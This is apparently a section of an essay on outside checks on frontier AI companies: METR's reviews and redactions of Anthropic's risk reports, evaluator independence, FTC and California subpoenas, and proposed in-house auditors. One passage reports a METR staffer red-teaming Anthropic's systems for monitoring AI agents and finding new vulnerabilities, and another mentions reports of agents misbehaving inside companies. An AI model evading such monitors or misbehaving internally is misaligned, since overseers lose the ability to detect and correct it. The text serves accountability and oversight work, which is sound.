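In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question had been low, but thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR therefore judged that the August report had understated the acceleration, but not that it had hidden an imminent danger. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

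This is good evidence that an evaluator can correct a company's public account, but it is not an example of the tribal knowledge paradox, because Anthropic's experts had written down the more worrying possibility in a report that goes to the chief executive and the board. The public version left out some of that information. Employees who read the full version could also have objected to the public wording, but it is not known whether any did.

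METR has also found problems that staff may not have known about. Its 2026 updates list two such exercises. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, with a colleague from Redwood Research, uncovered more. Employees can't report what they haven't noticed, so outside evaluators are useful even at a company where everyone speaks freely.

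### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other AI developers. METR was able to publish its main conclusions, disclose that the redactions mattered and include a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because details of how a company doubled its rate of progress are among the most useful things a rival could learn, and they meet the earlier test for genuine security secrets. But the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR. The chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about them in November, and the company refused to give MPs the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, accepted in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that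 this makes METR's work "hard for others to verify".

Companies don't always redact so heavily. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. They redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. This may be because evidence that an agent misbehaved is less useful to a competitor than evidence of how to train a better one.

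### Whether evaluators depend on goodwill

Anthropic and OpenAI give outside evaluators access voluntarily and can withdraw it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and isn't independent. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

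Money is less of a problem than access. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need Anthropic's fees. But an organisation that exists to study frontier models can't do much without access to them, and it might soften a report to make sure it is invited to write the next one. METR's reviews of Anthropic are some evidence against this. After its review of the February risk report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version, and in November it published an unwelcome conclusion about the August report. But readers can't see the criticisms an evaluator decided not to make, so a few harsh reports aren't conclusive.

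Evaluators could also leak. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so one careless or bribed evaluator could expose two rivals' methods. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. Clearing the same evaluators every year and having them work on company devices would reduce the risk but would make them look more like staff.

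### When companies have to answer

Some authorities can investigate a developer without its consent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in October that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. According to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

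California has used the same kind of power. In September, the state served a subpoena on OpenAI during an investigation that included the Hugging Face incident (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November it sued, alleging that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The incident was public before the state began its formal investigation, so the case doesn't show that an employee's report can start one.

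Legal compulsion removes two of the weaknesses of voluntary access. Anthropic could decline a written request from MPs because the evidence was commercially sensitive, but that reason alone won't usually defeat an FTC subpoena, since the agency has a duty to protect trade secrets it obtains. Managers will also find it harder to call an employee disloyal if she has to testify.

Investigators still have to know what to ask. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive practices, so it may not pursue a danger that the company never misdescribed to customers. If it questions only executives, it will learn only what they know, and under the tribal knowledge paradox they may be the wrong people to ask. It could learn more by demanding the dated messages in which staff first described an incident, then asking the managers above them when each had read those messages.

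California may go further. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Newsom had signed legislation on independent audits by mid-September. In December, lawmakers proposed stationing independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (PYMNTS, 2026). Giving auditors a legal right to be there would answer Gyges's objection about revocable access. To also help employees, the law would need to let any of them speak to an auditor without the company's approval, and add auditors to the list of people SB 53 allows them to tell.
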